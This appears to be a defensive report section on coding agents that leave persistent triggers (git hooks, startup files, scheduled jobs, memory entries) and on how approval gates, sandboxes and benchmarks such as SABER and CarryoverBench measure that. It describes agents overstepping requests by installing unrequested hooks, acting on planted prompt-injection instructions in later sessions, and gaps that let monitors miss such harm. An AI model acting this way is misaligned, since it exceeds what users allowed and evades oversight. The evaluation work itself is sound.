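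| Startup files in the home directory | No | Compare with a baseline |
| Scheduled jobs and services | No | List them before and after the session |
| Agent settings, memory and tool servers | Only if the project tracks them | Compare with a baseline |

A baseline is a record of what these places contained before the session. A short program can store a content hash for each file in the inventory, then report any file that is new, missing or different after the session. Only changes without a matching approval record need further attention. The agent must not be able to write to the baseline, or it could update the hashes along with the files.

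The comparison should happen before the trigger fires. Opening a new terminal for it would run any startup file the agent had changed, so a terminal that was already open or a separate account is safer. The check on Git's hooks has to come before the next commit. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review every path that was left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

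File-integrity monitoring makes the same comparison continuously and raises an alert when a watched file changes. It can catch a change an agent makes midway through a long session, or one a hook makes weeks later. But installers and updates also change startup files and services, so someone has to decide which alerts matter.

The agent's own logs can help a security team interpret an alert that a process started or a file changed. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines such alerts from its computers with records of what Codex did. An AI system looks up the user's request, the tool calls and the approval decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team, who judge whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious. OpenAI gives no figures for how well this works.

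A stored trigger makes it harder to trace an action back to the agent. If a Git hook contacts an unfamiliar server when a developer commits, the alert shows Git and the developer's account, and Codex may not have run for weeks. To link the hook to the agent, an investigator has to search old Codex logs for the hook's file path. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, so a team needs to turn on export in advance and keep the logs for at least as long as a stored item might last.

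### Setup and lost convenience

Anthropic rates the effort needed to set up each kind of isolation for Claude Code. The last column combines restrictions that its documentation describes.

| Option | Setup effort | What the user has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | Minimal on a Mac, low on Linux | Some tools fail, and native Windows isn't supported |
| Sandbox runtime | Low | It is an early preview, and users must list the paths and sites it can use |
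| Development container | Medium | Needs Docker, and someone has to maintain the firewall's list of allowed sites |
| Custom container | Medium to high | The team has to design and maintain it |
| Virtual machine | High | A separate operating system to run |
| Cloud session | None | Needs a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account |

The shell sandbox breaks some everyday tools. Docker doesn't work in it, most database programs can't connect even to a permitted server, and on a Mac, Git can't connect over SSH, a common way to reach a code server. Each failure gives users a reason to exempt a tool or turn the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues classed 41 of their 290 reports as cases where a sandbox suited the work badly, and found that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push some users to disable it.

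YoloFS avoids many of these failures because it lets the agent write but stages the changes for review. It also has little effect on speed. Reading and writing a large staged file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system, and accepting more than 100,000 changed files added 3.5 seconds. But it needs its own Linux kernel module, and someone has to review the changes.

For routine work, a container with its own copy of the project probably gives the most protection for the effort. It removes most stored triggers without anyone needing to recognize them, and whatever reaches the developer arrives as a branch they can read. The developer still has to review that branch before running anything in it, and the server should be set not to run a changed CI workflow until someone approves it.

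## Testing whether the approval system catches deferred harm

Suppose an agent's test task is to fix a project's formatting, and the agent also adds a hook that will later commit a scratch file. If scoring stops when the agent finishes, the run counts as safe because the code is formatted and every file is intact. The approval gate missed the hook, but the test doesn't record the miss because nobody made a commit or looked in the hooks directory.

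A test of deferred harm needs an action that sets up a trigger and a way to detect what the trigger later causes. One way to detect this is to fire the trigger and record what changes. For example, if the agent has installed a Git hook, the tester can make a commit after the agent's session has closed. The tester should commit from an ordinary terminal, outside the agent's sandbox, so that the hook runs with the developer's access.

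The other way to test is to have a checker program inspect the stored files and settings without running them. This is quicker and works for triggers that are hard to reproduce, such as a monthly job. But the checker needs a rule for deciding which stored items are harmful, and a rule that counted every new hook as harmful would give a high score to an approval system that blocked all of them.

The test also needs harmless counterparts to the harmful cases, such as a hook that the user asked for and that formats only the staged files. The tester should record what the agent attempted, because a task can end safely when the agent never tries to store anything, and that result doesn't show that the approval system works.

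### How SABER scores a run

SABER, the benchmark that judges coding agents by the state they leave a project in, has a category for stored actions. Each task runs in a new Docker container with a small project, including source code, configuration files and, if needed, a database or Git history. The agent gets a request, a shell and, in some tasks, other tools. Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on 716 tasks without an approval gate. Wu and colleagues later tested approval systems on the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

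The persistence category has 64 shell-only tasks and covers "durable hooks or configuration changes that affect later sessions or commands". Its examples are scheduled jobs, shell startup files, services, autostart entries, git hooks and global configuration, which include many of the operating-system and Git triggers in the inventory.

A run ends when the agent stops calling tools, uses up its allowed steps or hits a fatal error. Scoring then uses three kinds of evidence.

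1. A program compares the agent's commands and tool calls with patterns that the task's designers marked as harmful.
2. It checks the recorded changes of state against general rules on matters such as destructive file changes and leaked data.
3. A language model reads the request, the actions and the conversation, and looks for harm that the patterns miss, such as several ordinary steps that combine badly. It can add a violation but can't cancel one that the program found.

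The program found 69.8% of the 6,015 harmful runs, and the model found the rest. Human reviewers agreed with the final label in 350 of 360 sampled runs that involved the model. The labels therefore seem fairly reliable about what happened during a run.

The test does not cover what happens after the agent stops. Hu and colleagues describe no later step in which someone commits, logs in or waits for a scheduled job. The recorded changes could include a stored file, but Wu and colleagues examined the scoring program and found that it infers effects from the text of the commands. A persistence violation is therefore good evidence that the agent took an arming action, but weak evidence of what the stored item would do.

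The same audit found false alarms. The original program treated any change to scheduled jobs as a violation, even when the user had asked for a program to start automatically, and one of its patterns matched a command that only lists existing jobs. When the agent wrote a script to a file, the original program also treated the script's text as commands the agent had run.

Wu and colleagues corrected all of these. After the last correction, the program applies its harmful-command patterns only to text that runs. This makes sense for immediate harm, since writing a script doesn't run it, but the patterns no longer flag harmful lines in stored scripts, which the original program could do by accident. The rule on persistence or the language model may still catch such a script.

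SABER also has no harmless counterparts, because every task contains a danger. If an agent refuses a task it could have completed safely, the scoring counts the agent as incapable instead of safe. This prevents a model from doing well by refusing everything, but it doesn't show how often a gate would block a useful hook.

### SABER's persistence results

Across the 13 models, 75.8% of runs on persistence tasks contained a violation, close to the 73.8% for all categories. These percentages exclude runs in which the model failed to do anything useful or refused unnecessarily. Harm spread beyond the task's intended target in 25.4% of persistence runs, compared with 16.1% for the next-highest category. This is the closest SABER comes to measuring deferred harm, but the scoring derives it from changes recorded during the run.

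Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall violation rate, at 54.7%. On persistence tasks, its rate was 36.7% when the danger came from instructions planted in the project and 88.0% when the user asked for something that the project's own files showed to be unsafe. A builder who tested only against planted instructions would have missed the higher rate.

The formatter hook belongs to SABER's remaining scenario, in which the agent goes wrong by itself. Every model's persistence score there is 50%, 66.7% or 75%. The scores take so few values because there are few tasks. The shell-only set has only four, so a single task can change a model's score by 25 points.

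How researchers count can also change a score considerably. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 79.6% of runs according to Hu and colleagues and 52.7% according to Wu and colleagues. Including the excluded runs would reduce the first figure to about 69%. The corrected scoring and the smaller set of tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference.

### What other benchmarks score

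Most other public benchmarks that test for accidental harm by coding agents also stop checking when the agent finishes. Zhong and colleagues tested the staged file system YoloFS by comparing the files with the expected result right after each run. Wu and colleagues' extended version has the safe twins that SABER lacks, but its 102 dangerous tasks are 51 immediate deletions and 51 immediate overwrites, so an approval system could score perfectly on them and still approve every harmful hook.

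*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 150 coding tasks with two hidden test programs. One checks whether the agent did the job, and the other checks for a particular kind of harm. Four frontier agents did the job in 95.1% of runs on average, but did it without the harm in only 37.0%. These rates don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a weaker agent had caused harm.

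The harm test runs once, on the final state of the sandbox. It could detect a stored hook if the designers wrote it to check for one, but it would miss any harm they hadn't chosen to test for in that task. It would also miss a permission that the agent widened and then restored. Human reviewers judged 84% of 25 sampled tasks valid, so some of the harm tests are probably wrong.

Other researchers score the agent's actions instead of the result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) logs both shell commands and the agent's internal file edits during harmless tasks, which covers both ways of writing a hook, and counts actions outside the scope of the request. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a grader reads the transcript and considers, among other things, whether the agent undid an unrequested action before the end.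 That distinction makes sense for a hook that the agent removes before anyone commits.

The clearest example of a test that continues past the first session is CarryoverBench, from *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tests personal assistants that keep a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. In 66 of its 101 attack tasks, something the agent reads contains a planted instruction to store an entry for later. The researchers then start five new sessions in sequence and record separately whether the agent stored the entry and whether a later session acted on it.

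The rate at which agents store harmful memories can be quite different from the rate at which they act on them. GLM-5 stored a harmful memory in 9 of 36 tasks but acted on it in only 4, so inspecting only the memory file would have more than doubled the apparent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 8 such memories. It acted on 6 in the next session and all 8 in the one after, so firing the trigger once would have missed two. The gap should be smaller for a git hook, which doesn't depend on a model's choice.

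Scoring the stages separately also showed where defences worked. Xu and colleagues tried three text-based defences, such as a warning to treat stored notes with caution. When these reduced harm, they mostly did so by stopping the agent from storing the entry. They rarely changed what happened after an entry was stored. This supports checking entries when the agent writes them. However, the experiment tested models without an approval gate, and every stored entry came from an attacker, so it doesn't show how a gate would handle an overeager agent.

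| Test | What it scores | When scoring stops | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | Commands, recorded changes and a model's judgement | When the agent stops | None |
| YoloFS tests, extended version | Damage to one protected file | After the run | 102 safe twins |
| VeriHarm-Bench | One chosen harm in the final state | After the run | None |
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | Logged actions outside the request | During the run | Every request is harmless, but there are no paired cases for a gate |
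| CarryoverBench | Storing and later use, separately | After five later sessions | 12 ordinary tasks |

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has a better balance of harmful and harmless cases. Each set has 26 attack scenarios, 14 plain harmless ones and 14 hard harmless ones. For an approval gate, the hard cases should include hooks and startup-file edits that users want, because it is easy for a gate to allow README edits.

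### What a small sample can show

A gate that blocks all 64 harmful actions in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is p and the actions are independent, the probability that it blocks all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%.

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 64:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046
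```

A system that catches all 64 harmful actions could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 4.6%. If the 64 are spread over six kinds of trigger, each kind has about ten, and a system that catches all ten could still miss 26% of that kind. To show that the miss rate for one kind is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 harmful actions of that kind without a miss. The same formula applies to false blocks, so a system that blocks none of 28 harmless actions could still have a false-block rate of about 10%.

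When a test finds misses, the tester can calculate a range around the observed rate. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode corresponds to 9 misses in 52 real overeager actions. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions from small samples, runs from about 9% to 30%. At those rates, auto mode would miss between two and six of 20 dangerous actions. Wu and colleagues quote the 17% without the sample size, which makes it look more precise than it is.

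By the same calculation, we can learn little about individual approval systems from SABER's persistence tasks. Wu and colleagues include only tasks that had a final verdict for every system they compared, and their percentages are consistent with including 54 of the 64 tasks.

| System | Harmful outcomes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 11 of 54 (20.4%) | 12–33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 13–35% |
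| Claude Code auto mode | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 9–29% |
| CARE | 5 of 54 (9.3%) | 4–20% |
| Caper | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 3–18% |

All these intervals overlap. One guardrail model did slightly worse than no approval, probably by chance. Comparing the systems task by task would be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but it would still cover only 54 tasks.

These percentages also depend on how often the agent attempts harm, so they are not the gate's miss rate. Their denominator includes tasks in which the agent may never have tried anything harmful. Without approval, only 11 tasks ended in harm. If the agent also made 11 harmful attempts under Caper, the gate missed 4 of them, a miss rate of 36% (interval 15% to 65%), compared with 7.4% over all tasks. This estimate is rough, because the agent behaves differently in each run and may try again after a block.

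The intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent, but many are related. Hu and colleagues created 261 of their tasks by expanding earlier ones, and the 102 dangerous tasks in the extended YoloFS tests come from 13 projects. A gate that gets one task wrong may get all the related tasks wrong too, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

Some methods also give misleading confidence intervals for perfect scores. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on the 12 tasks without an attack, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. They calculated the interval by repeatedly sampling from the results, which always gives 100% when every result is perfect. If each task were pass or fail, a model with a 20% chance of failing each one would still pass all 12 about 7% of the time.

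### Questions about a vendor's claim

A buyer who hears that a product "blocks 95% of dangerous actions" can ask the vendor these questions.

- **Which classes of trigger did the test include?** The vendor should give the number of harmful attempts and misses for each class. A good average may come mostly from deletions.
- **When did scoring stop?** If it stopped with the agent's session, ask whether anyone inspected the stored files. If someone fired the triggers, ask from which account and how many times.
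- **What was the false-block rate?** It should come from harmless actions that resemble the dangerous ones, including hooks and scheduled jobs that users requested.
- **Who ran the test, and who chose the cases?** A vendor can tune a product to its own cases without meaning to. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access-control defences on a shared benchmark, so two vendors' percentages usually can't be compared unless someone runs both products on the same tasks.
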